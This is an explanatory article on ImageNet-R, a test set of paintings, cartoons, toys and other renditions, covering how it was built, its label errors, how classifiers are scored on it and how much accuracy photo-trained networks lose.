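# ImageNet-R: why image classifiers trained on photographs fail on art, drawings and other renditions

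## What is a photo-trained classifier, and why has it seen so little art?

ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) is a test set for image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure how well classifiers recognize familiar objects in paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions, meaning any depiction that is not an ordinary photograph of the real thing. A standard classifier trained only on photographs got 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the test's 200 kinds of object wrong, and 63.9% of the renditions. Any explanation of that difference has to begin with the training pictures, which in nearly all of this research came from ImageNet.

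### ImageNet

ImageNet is a database of labelled pictures, begun in 2007. Deng (2012), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition*, gave its size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

Most researchers use only a subset, ImageNet-1K, which grew out of a competition that ran yearly from 2010 to 2017. The competition became famous in 2012, when a deep neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry by a wide margin (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). The 2012 version of the dataset is still the standard one. It has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Researchers keep another 50,000 images, fifty per class, out of training so that they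 can test on them. Some of the classes are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog.

The ImageNet team collected pictures from the web by entering each class's WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. They also searched with words from the parent category added ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then looked at grids of candidate images and clicked on those that contained the object. The team kept an image only if enough workers agreed on it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) stress in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers judged one proposed label at a time, without knowing what the other classes were. Even so, Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 wrong labels when they checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand.

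### From a picture to a name

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through many layers of arithmetic and produces 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. There is no score for "none of these" or "this is a drawing", so the network returns one of the 1,000 class names whatever the picture shows.

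Training requires a measure of how wrong the classifier's scores are. The usual method first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For example, a toy classifier with three classes might give logits of 5 for great white shark, 3 for tiger shark and 1 for goldfish. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is 0.14 if the picture shows a great white shark and 2.14 if it shows a tiger shark. Training repeatedly shows the network labelled images and adjusts its millions of internal weights slightly each time to reduce the loss.

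Top-1 error is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is not the labelled one, and accuracy is 100% minus that. It is stricter than the measure used in the ImageNet (2012) competition, which let an algorithm list up to five classes per image so that it would not be penalised for naming a second object that really was in the picture. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of the ImageNet images they examined contain objects from at least two classes. Top-1 accuracy was about 10% lower on those images, but the gap nearly disappeared when they accepted the name of any object present. Some of the top-1 error on ordinary photographs is therefore an artefact of the labels.

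By 2014, classifiers were almost as accurate as people on photographs when allowed five guesses per image. Karpathy, who built an interface for testing human annotators on the ImageNet competition's images, reports an error of about 5.1% for the best annotator after a lot of training, compared with 6.7% for GoogLeNet, a 2014 network.

### Photos only

The workers who filtered ImageNet also had an instruction about style, which Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Deng's dissertation, quote as "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the labelling task to collect a new test set, and they reproduce the original worker interface next to their own. Both versions tell workers to leave out drawings and paintings.

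The instruction made sense because the competition was about finding and annotating photographs, but it did not work perfectly. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) counts 16 renditions in a sample of 1,000 validation images. A rule against drawings and paintings also keeps out flat art much more reliably than sculptures and toys, since a photograph of a statue is still a photograph. At one stage, about half of the new great white shark images collected by Recht and colleagues showed museum models or outdoor statues. ImageNet's own validation images had fewer artificial sharks, so the team replaced some of theirs.

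A network's training loss depends only on the training images. If those are almost all photographs, training barely rewards the network for giving an ink drawing of a shark a high shark score, or penalises it for giving the drawing a high score for something else. Many different settings of the weights would do equally well on the photographs but differ widely on drawings, and the training data provide little basis for choosing between them. The network may still get drawings right if whatever it uses to recognise sharks in photographs is also present in the drawings, but this has to be tested.

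### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. The term comes from statistics. If we treat the training images and their labels as draws from one probability distribution and the test images and their labels as draws from another, a shift is any difference between the two distributions. With renditions, the labels keep their meaning (a drawn shark still counts as a shark), but the images look different.

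Not every shift between training and test images lowers accuracy. ImageNet's training images come from several search engines and its validation images almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, but this seems to make no difference. Recht and colleagues trained five copies of one standard network, each time holding back a different batch of training images to test on. With five guesses allowed per image, accuracy was between 92.5% and 92.7% on the held-back batches and 92.5% on the Flickr images.

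Their new test set had the same 1,000 classes, with images from Flickr and nearly identical instructions for workers to accept only photographs, but all 67 models they tested lost accuracy on it. ResNet-50, the network behind many of the results on ImageNet-R, fell from 76.1% to 63.3% top-1 accuracy. How much of that drop reflects a real weakness is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later re-analysis that put the drop at only 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in how the new set was assembled.

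Researchers have since built several such tests for ImageNet classifiers. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) lists some of them, including ImageNet-Sketch, made of sketches, paintings and illustrations, and ImageNet-A, made of images that most often fool a ResNet-50. Art differs from the training photographs far more than new photographs from the same website do, so some loss of accuracy on renditions is expected. The comparison with people makes the size of that loss interesting.

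### People and line drawings

Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju tested how much people depend on colour and surface detail in *Surface versus edge-based determinants of visual recognition* (1988). In five experiments, they showed slides of common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds. Each object appeared both as a professional colour photograph and as a simplified line drawing of its main parts. Participants either named the object or judged whether it matched a name given beforehand. One format did slightly better under some conditions of timing or masking, but reaction times and error rates were almost identical across the experiments overall. Colour did not help even for objects such as bananas, which have a distinctive colour.

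The result fitted a theory that Biederman (1987) had already proposed, in which people recognise an object from a few simple volumes and their arrangement, and a few points along each edge are enough to identify those volumes. A line drawing keeps the edges and leaves out nearly everything else, so if the theory is right, it should lose little of the information people need to recognise the object.

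Later studies found that people sometimes name photographs faster than drawings. In *Photographs of manipulable objects are named more quickly than the same objects*, Salmon, Matheson and McMullen (2014) had 46 people name 222 objects in both formats. Photographs were named faster when the object was one that people can grasp and use with one hand, but the format made no difference to speed for other objects. *Examining the influence of picture format on children's naming responses* reviews other experiments with adults, including one in which colour and photographic detail made naming both quicker and more accurate, and another in which naming times fell step by step from line drawings to greyscale photographs to colour photographs. Biederman and Ju's finding that drawings are named as quickly and accurately as photographs is therefore too strong as a general rule. The studies differ on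 how much a photograph helps, but the people in them could also name drawings well.

People see drawings all their lives, while a photo-trained classifier sees hardly any, but people do not need that experience to recognise line drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition for Natural Images* summarises evidence that people can recognise them with no previous exposure, that infants can do so a few months after birth, and that the ability holds across a wide range of styles and levels of detail. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which chimpanzees recognised line drawings too. A visual system can therefore recognise drawings of real objects without learning drawings separately, so a lack of art in the training data does not by itself make failure inevitable. However, this evidence does not establish that people find embroidery or graffiti as easy to recognise as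 line drawings.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

"Photo-trained" describes what a classifier learned from, not how it is built. Nearly all the networks in this research use one of two designs.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often three by three, that computes a weighted sum at every position, so it detects the same local pattern wherever it occurs. The first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine those responses over larger and larger areas. ResNet-50, the usual baseline, is a convolutional network with 50 layers and 25.5 million weights; ResNet-152 is a deeper version with 60 million. "Res" is short for residual, because each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. ResNet-50 reduces the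 image to 2,048 numbers, and its last layer turns these into the 1,000 logits.

A vision transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2020, first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then repeatedly updates all the vectors through self-attention, in which every patch takes in information from every other patch, in proportions that the network computes for each image. A patch showing a fin can therefore use information from a patch showing a tail in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from distant regions. The final layer again produces one logit per class.

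### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, falls outside the definition of a photo-trained classifier. It learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, with no fixed list of classes, and nobody told workers to exclude drawings. It is relevant here both as an alternative to photo-trained classifiers and as a tool for studying their mistakes.

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder, which can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns a picture into a vector. The text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length, so pictures and texts are points in one shared space. In training, CLIP compares every image in a batch of image–text pairs with every text in the batch. Training adjusts the weights to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones. After enough training, the vectors for a picture of a shark and the words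 for it point in similar directions.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the space had only three dimensions (CLIP's has several hundred) and the image encoder turned a picture into (2, 1, 2). Suppose also that the text encoder turned "a photo of a great white shark" into (1, 2, 2) and "a photo of a goldfish" into (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have length 3. The products for the shark text add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, and dividing by 3 × 3 gives a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89. For the goldfish text they add up to 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 0.44, so the picture is closer to the shark text.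 In practice, CLIP's similarities between images and texts lie much closer together than this, so small differences determine which text is the best match.

The same comparison lets CLIP classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. One writes "a photo of a [class]" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, encodes these sentences once, encodes the image, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with it. The cosines serve as the logits, and top-1 error is computed as before. Because the classes are text, one can also change the wording, for instance to "a drawing of a [class]", or compare an image with a word such as "illustration" that names no object.

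## How was ImageNet-R built, and what is in it?

ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues sought out such pictures to build ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. It is a test set with no training images.

### The 200 classes

The idea of using 200 classes instead of all 1,000 came from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They wanted every mistake to be a serious one, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than one that many people would also make, such as taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier.

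Renditions also make similar breeds harder for annotators to tell apart. The two terriers differ mainly in their ears, which stand up on a Norwich and fold over on a Norfolk, and a cartoon or plush toy may not get the ears right. Annotators would often have to guess the breed, and the test would count a classifier's answer as wrong if it differed from the guess. Leaving out such pairs makes the labels more reliable.

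Hendrycks and colleagues also chose classes by how easily they could find renditions of them, so they included strawberries but not radiators. The 200 classes do not include triceratops, which the researchers mention as one of a handful of classes that already have many renditions in ImageNet. Nobody can photograph a live triceratops, so a classifier has to learn the class from models, skeletons and pictures, and testing it on more of these would not measure a shift away from photographs.

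The full list, in the supplement by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 112 animals, including the goldfish, the gorilla and 31 dog breeds. Another 64 classes are man-made objects, such as the accordion, lighthouse, school bus and guillotine, and 19 are food or drink. The remaining five are the acorn, volcano, spider web, baseball player and scuba diver.

The list does not strictly follow the rule about similar classes. It includes both the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mostly in size, and a drawing on a blank page gives no clue to size. It also includes the leopard, the snow leopard and the cheetah, although ImageNet-A left out the snow leopard for being too rare. Some errors on ImageNet-R may therefore come from confusing classes that are hard to tell apart in a drawing.

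Choosing classes by how many renditions were available also means that the test covers things people like to draw, sew and sculpt. It gives little evidence of how well a classifier would recognise renditions of less popular subjects, such as a painting of a radiator.

Classes have 150 images on average, but their sizes vary. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the images by class and begins with about 80 Afghan hounds, so that class seems to be only about half the average size. Larger classes have more influence on top-1 error because it is the share of all images misclassified, not an average over classes.

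### From a Flickr search to a test image

Most of the images come from Flickr. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for a class name together with a style name, for example "lighthouse cartoon". The styles they list include flat pictures (painting, cartoon, line drawing, graffiti, tattoo, graphics and pattern), solid objects (sculpture, toy, plush object and plastic object), embroidery, origami, "video game" and simply "art", and they say there were others. The summary on Hugging Face also mentions sketches and DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work.

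These styles differ widely, but none of them shows the real object. A painting can keep a tiger's colours and shading while replacing its fur with brushstrokes. An origami tiger keeps the body's rough shape but has the surface of folded paper. A picture of a plush tiger is a normal photograph of a solid object. Each image's label names only the object, so a cartoon tiger and a plush tiger both belong to the class "tiger".

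A search for "lighthouse cartoon" also returns pictures that are not cartoons of lighthouses, so Mechanical Turk workers selected the correct ones. They used a modified version of the interface that Recht and colleagues had used to collect new photographs for their ImageNet test set. Graduate students then checked that each selected image had the correct label and did not fit more than one.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, some top-1 errors occur because the picture contains a second object. If the graduate students did their job well, such errors should be less common on ImageNet-R, so they are unlikely to explain why classifiers make more mistakes on the renditions.

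After the two rounds of checking, people should be able to recognise every image from Flickr. However, the workers already knew which object they were looking for, and confirming that a piece of graffiti shows a hyena is easier than naming the animal with no hint. The selection process therefore does not measure how many mistakes people would make on the same test.

### The line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch

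Some of the line drawings come from an older test set, ImageNet-Sketch. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test their training method, which discourages a network from relying on small patches of an image. They made a new set because existing sketch collections did not match ImageNet's classes. The largest one they mention, *Quick Draw!*, has 345 classes.

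They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, with the colour filter set to black and white, and took 100 results for each of the 1,000 classes. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They wanted 50 images per class, as in ImageNet's validation set, and where fewer were left, they added flipped and rotated copies. Their paper reports 50,000 images in total, although the version that *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* examines has 50,889.

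Hendrycks and colleagues added these drawings to ImageNet-R, except for horizontally mirrored duplicates, completely black images, and the entire "pirate ship" class, which they say was collected incorrectly. Pirate ship is still one of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so its images must come from elsewhere. The researchers do not mention removing the rotated copies, so some may still be in the set.

"The Many Faces of Robustness" also does not report how many drawings in ImageNet-R came from ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, so 200 classes could supply at most about 10,000, or a third of ImageNet-R. The exclusions make the actual number lower, but line drawings could still be one of the most common styles in the set. Because the two sets share images, results on them are not independent.

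### One style or many

The images in ImageNet-Sketch are nearly all in one style, black-and-white drawings with very little surface detail. A high error rate shows that a classifier has trouble with these drawings, but not whether the missing colour or the missing surface detail causes the errors, because nearly every image lacks both.

ImageNet-R covers many more kinds of depiction, but its overall error rate is an average over all of them. Suppose a third of the images were line drawings and a new training method reduced the error only on those, by 30 percentage points. The overall error would fall by 10 points, which would look like a general improvement on art. Two classifiers with the same overall error could also fail on different styles.

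The classes differ as well. ImageNet-Sketch has all 1,000, including both terriers, so more of its errors are likely to be confusions between similar classes. A higher error on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-R therefore does not necessarily mean that sketches are harder than other renditions.

### A mistaken description

Many researchers download ImageNet-R through the online dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The catalogue wrongly describes the set as "keeping only those images that ResNet-50 models fail to correctly classify". Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter, and their ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of the images correctly. That figure would be close to zero if they had kept only the images the model misclassified.

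The fragment almost certainly comes from TensorFlow's description of ImageNet-A, where the same words are part of a complete sentence and are true. In the ImageNet-R entry, the fragment follows a full stop and starts with a lower-case letter, as if someone had adapted the older text and forgotten to delete the end.

To filter photographs for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph and discarded it if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed. A further step to make the errors more varied left 1,452, from which they chose 80 by hand. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 2.2% of the finished ImageNet-A right.

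A high error rate on ImageNet-A is partly a result of how the images were chosen, at least for networks similar to the two used to filter them. ImageNet-R's images were chosen by object and style, without checking how any classifier labelled them, so its error rate is a fairer measure of how classifiers cope with renditions that people can recognise.

A filter of this kind can also select for wrong labels, because a classifier that names the object correctly still fails if the label is wrong. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using ImageNet validation photographs that other researchers had relabelled. About 11% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 of his ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong. ImageNet-A seems to have avoided the problem, perhaps because people picked the final images. One annotator found wrong labels on 10%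 of the 140 ImageNet-A images they were able to judge.

### How many of the images are renditions?

Prasanna Mayilvahanan, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues sorted 1,000 of ImageNet-R's images by hand for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* and found 859 renditions, 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones. They needed test sets without ordinary photographs for their experiments on models trained on web images.

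In ImageNet-R, renditions are distinguished from natural images by their texture. Images that preserve the fine surface detail of real objects count as natural, while those with flat or simplified surfaces count as renditions. Images with strong elements of both, or that fit neither description, are ambiguous.

Under this rule, a tattoo of a scorpion is ambiguous if the hand or back under it is clearly visible, because the scorpion is a drawing but the skin around it has the detail of a photograph. A sculpture of a lion with real objects around it is ambiguous for the same reason. Both count as renditions by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, since neither animal is real, so the 119 ambiguous images are not all mistakes in the construction of ImageNet-R. The texture rule also counts high-quality computer renders as natural, so a realistic animal from a video game could be a rendition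 in ImageNet-R and a natural image in the audit.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a project to relabel ImageNet's validation photographs, uses a definition closer to the original. It defines a rendition as anything that looks like a member of the class but is really a toy, a drawing or some other artificial version. A toy therefore counts however realistic its surface is.

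Mayilvahanan's team then trained two classifiers to sort the rest, starting from CLIP and using 13,000 hand-labelled images from LAION, a large public collection of web images and captions. One classifier detected natural images and the other detected renditions, and the team called an image ambiguous if their results did not agree. The team ran both classifiers once with default settings and once with strict settings, which they chose so that 98% of the validation images selected for a category belonged to it.

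| Test set and method | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, 1,000 images by hand | 2.2% | 85.9% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet-R, all images, default settings | 9.8% | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ImageNet-R, all images, strict settings | 3.6% | 52.8% | 43.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, 1,000 images by hand | 4.9% | 93.7% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, all images, default settings | 3.7% | 85.3% | 11.0% |
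| ImageNet-Sketch, all images, strict settings | 1.2% | 67.9% | 30.9% |

The automatic figures make ImageNet-R look much less pure than the hand count does, but "ambiguous" means different things in each. The human annotator's label describes the picture, while the software's label only means that two classifiers disagreed, which can easily happen with a clear painting.

When the team checked the rendition classifier, at its strict settings, against the hand labels for ImageNet-R, nearly everything it selected was a rendition, but it found only 60% of the renditions. If 85.9% of the whole set are renditions, it should select 0.60 × 85.9%, or about 52%, which is almost exactly the share it did select. The low automatic share is therefore consistent with a set that consists mostly of renditions.

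The hand count is the better, though imperfect, estimate of what ImageNet-R contains. One researcher did the main labelling of the LAION images, at 750 to 1,000 per hour, or around four seconds each. When two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of these images, the majority agreed with the original label 93% of the time. The paper lists ImageNet-R among the test sets that are considerably contaminated, meaning that at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite category. ImageNet-R meets that threshold only under the default settings, since the hand count found 2.2% natural images.

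For their own experiments, the team kept only the images that passed the strict settings. This cleaned version of ImageNet-R has 15,847 images and still covers all 200 classes. It is useful for ensuring that a test contains no photographic texture, but it discards many genuine renditions, especially those that keep some realistic detail.

### Wrong labels

An image can be a genuine rendition and still have the wrong class label. Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum number of wrong labels in ImageNet-R without relabeling it. They used two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes, so if both choose the same class and it differs from the label, the label is probably wrong.

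Sometimes the two models make the same mistake, however, so the team first measured how often this happens on ImageNet photographs with corrected labels. Among photographs from ImageNet-R's classes on which the models agreed, their shared answer was wrong 2.97% of the time. On ImageNet-R, they agreed on 22,622 images and contradicted the label on 4.99% of those. The team attributed the difference to wrong labels:

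(0.0499 − 0.0297) × 22,622 ≈ 457

Their own figure, presumably from unrounded percentages, is 456, or 1.5% of ImageNet-R. The same method gives 2,861 wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch, or 5.6%.

This calculation assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on renditions than on photographs, which is doubtful. In the same paper, both models were less accurate on the renditions among ImageNet's validation images than on single-label images in general, by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.8 for SigLIP2-g. Some of the 456 labels may therefore be correct, and both models may have misclassified a difficult drawing. But the method also leaves out the 7,378 images on which the models disagreed, where wrong labels could be more common. The result is better read as a rough estimate than as a strict minimum.

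Even so, wrong labels of this kind can explain very little of the drop in accuracy on renditions. The two models contradicted about 1,130 of ImageNet-R's labels in total. If all of those labels were wrong, they would make up less than 4% of the set, while ResNet-50's error is 56 percentage points higher on ImageNet-R than on photographs of the same classes.

The labels of the sketches are less certain. According to Guo, nobody has independently relabelled the sketches in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark that combines difficult images from several ImageNet-style datasets. He had one annotator check a sample without seeing any model's answers, and 34% of the sketches the annotator could judge had the wrong label. That rate should not be applied to ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, because ImageNet-Hard includes only images that CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops, and selecting images this way favours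 those with wrong labels.

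## How much accuracy do photo-trained classifiers lose on renditions?

ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs but 36.1% of the images in ImageNet-R, a drop of 56.0 percentage points. The photographs are from ImageNet-200, the part of ImageNet's validation set that shows the same 200 classes. Random guessing among 200 classes would be right only 0.5% of the time, so a good deal of what the network learned from photographs carries over to renditions.

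Other researchers get nearly the same result. *Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation via Dynamic Sample Selection* (2023) gives an error of 63.8% for an unmodified ResNet-50, and *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) gives 64.6%, and 67.9% for the smaller ResNet-18. Bigger networks do somewhat better. Of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-1K, the best, an 88-million-weight ResNet variant called ResNeXt-101, still got 57.5% of the renditions wrong.

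### Why the comparison uses ImageNet-200

ResNet-50's error is 23.9% on the full ImageNet validation set but only 7.9% on photographs of the ImageNet-R classes. The full set is harder because it has far more classes that are easy to confuse, such as its 120 dog breeds. Comparing the 63.9% error on ImageNet-R with the full set's 23.9% gives a gap of 40.0 points, which understates the effect of style because the two tests also differ in their classes.

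Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) follow the same principle in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Whenever a shifted test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they compare accuracy on it with accuracy on ImageNet photographs of those classes alone.

ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-R still differ in class balance. ImageNet-200 has 50 photographs of each class, 10,000 in all, while some ImageNet-R classes are much larger than others. If the larger classes are also harder, part of the gap comes from the mix of classes. One could check this by computing the error for each class and averaging the 200 results.

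### Should the network choose among 200 classes or 1,000?

A photo-trained classifier produces 1,000 logits for every image, but the correct answer on ImageNet-R is always one of 200 classes. There are two ways to score it:

- Under the 200-class rule, the researcher keeps the 200 relevant logits, discards the other 800, and takes the highest that remains as the prediction.
- Under the 1,000-class rule, the highest of all 1,000 logits is the prediction, and any class outside the 200 counts as an error.

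Suppose a network classifies a cartoon of a lighthouse, and its highest logits are 7 for "comic book", 6 for "lighthouse" and 4 for "castle". "Comic book" is an ImageNet class but not one of the 200. The network therefore wrongly predicts "comic book" under the 1,000-class rule, but correctly predicts "lighthouse" under the 200-class rule.

The rule also changes how confident the network appears. The probability of "lighthouse" is 0.26 when the softmax includes all three classes, but rises to 0.88 when "comic book" is removed and the other logits stay the same.

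A network can never score higher under the 1,000-class rule than under the 200-class rule. If the correct class has the highest of all 1,000 logits, it also has the highest of the 200, but the reverse is not always true. A paper that uses the 1,000-class rule will therefore tend to report a higher error for the same network, and readers could mistake the difference for a weakness in the network.

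Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, call the 200-class rule standard practice. They do not report results for the same networks under the 1,000-class rule, so their paper does not show how much the choice of rule affects accuracy. The 1,000-class rule is easy to apply by accident because TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-R numbers its labels as positions among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so ordinary ImageNet test code runs on it without an error.

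The 1,000-class rule counts "comic book" as an error for a cartoon, even though it is a reasonable answer that names the medium. The rule also brings back the similar breeds that Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out, so a network could mislabel a drawing of a Labrador as another retriever outside the 200. But the 1,000-class rule is closer to ordinary use, where 800 of the classes aren't ruled out in advance. The 63.9% error rate under the 200-class rule therefore probably understates how often the same network would misname a rendition in practice.

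Predictions should be scored over the same set of classes for renditions and photographs. Using 1,000 classes for the renditions and 200 for the photographs would inflate the accuracy gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts predictions to the 200 classes on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-200.

### A small gap can belong to a bad classifier

The gap is the error rate on renditions minus the error rate on photographs, so it shrinks if a classifier does better on renditions or worse on photographs. A classifier that guessed at random would have an error rate of 99.5% on both sets and a gap of zero.

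Similarly, the smallest gap in the main results of Hendrycks and colleagues, 43.5 points, belongs to a ResNet-50 trained adversarially (on images altered to cause mistakes). That network also has the highest error on ImageNet-R, 68.6%. Its gap is small because it misclassifies 25.1% of ordinary photographs, more than three times the standard network's rate.

Looking only at the error on renditions can also mislead, because networks that do better on photographs usually do better on renditions too. A new training method may therefore lower the ImageNet-R error just by making the network better in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but the first loses far less accuracy. Judging them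 requires knowing what an ordinary model with 80% or 90% on the standard test would score on the shifted one.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues turned this into a measure called effective robustness. For a model f, let acc₁(f) be its accuracy on the standard test and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted test. Then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β is a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. They fit the curve to models trained without any special method for robustness. A model on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, and one above it does better on the shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

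They convert each accuracy to ln(accuracy / error), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line to the converted values. The line fitted their 78 standard models almost perfectly on the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected.

The figures in the Hendrycks and colleagues supplement are enough for a rough version on ImageNet-R. They give both error rates for six standard networks, three ResNets and three ResNeXts. Accuracy on ImageNet-200 ranges only from 92.1% to 93.8% among these, while accuracy on ImageNet-R ranges from 36.1% to 42.5%. A least-squares fit gives

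ln(acc₂ / err₂) ≈ 1.146 × ln(acc₁ / err₁) − 3.384

DeepAugment and AugMix add distorted copies of the photographs to the training data. A ResNet-50 trained with both has an accuracy of 92.0% on ImageNet-200 and 46.8% on ImageNet-R.

1. On the photographs, ln(0.920 / 0.080) = 2.442.
2. The line predicts 1.146 × 2.442 − 3.384 = −0.585 for the renditions.
3. Converting −0.585 back to an accuracy gives 35.8%.
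4. The effective robustness is 46.8 − 35.8 = 11.0 percentage points.

A method could raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both tests, as long as the shifted accuracy fell less than the curve predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the model's shifted accuracy minus that of the same model without the method. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

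| ResNet-50 with | ImageNet-200 error | ImageNet-R error | Gap | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 | −2.5 | +1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 | +11.0 | +10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 | no reliable estimate | −4.7 |

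The error rates and gaps in the table come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them and the fitted line. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, reduces the error on renditions by 1.1 points. But it also reduces the error on photographs, and the line predicts a larger improvement on renditions than that. The six standard networks lie up to 1.5 points from the line, so an effective robustness of −2.5 is only weak evidence that pretraining hurts robustness. It is better evidence that the 1.1-point improvement is no more than the lower error on photographs would predict.

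For adversarial training, the line would have to be extrapolated to an accuracy of 74.9%, far below that of any of the six networks it was fitted to. ResNet-18 offers a rough comparison instead. In the *ImageNet-Hard* measurements, ResNet-18 scores 69.5% on full ImageNet and 32.1% on ImageNet-R, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scores only 53.8% and 31.4%. The effective robustness of the adversarially trained network is therefore probably positive, but the standard network is still better for classifying drawings.

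According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing the size of the training set without changing the kind of images in it does not affect effective robustness on the natural shifts the paper considers. More images of the same kind move a model along the curve instead of above it. Effective robustness therefore helps separate real changes in how a model handles unfamiliar images from the ordinary benefits of more training data.

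Effective robustness is less trustworthy for comparing models trained on different kinds of data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) argue that ImageNet accuracy is a fair baseline only for models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on web images may do less well on ImageNet photographs because they differ slightly from its training data. The curve then predicts too low an accuracy for that model, which inflates its effective robustness. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that covered all the models' training data, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. Comparisons among photo-trained classifiers that all learned from ImageNet-1K do not have this problem.

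### Which styles are hardest?

An error of 63.9% could mean that the network does about equally badly on every style, or that it classifies paintings fairly well and fails almost completely on embroidery. The image file names record the style, so the error can be calculated separately for each one. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) gives art_0.jpg, cartoon_0.jpg and deviantart_0.jpg as examples. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of training tasks for image-and-text models, lists all 15 labels: art, cartoon, deviantart, embroidery, graffiti, graphic, misc, origami, painting, sculpture, sketch, sticker, tattoo, toy and videogame.

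The style categories are imprecise, since DeviantArt is a website, "misc" could be anything, and a painting is also art. They would still be good enough for a table of error by style, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not give.

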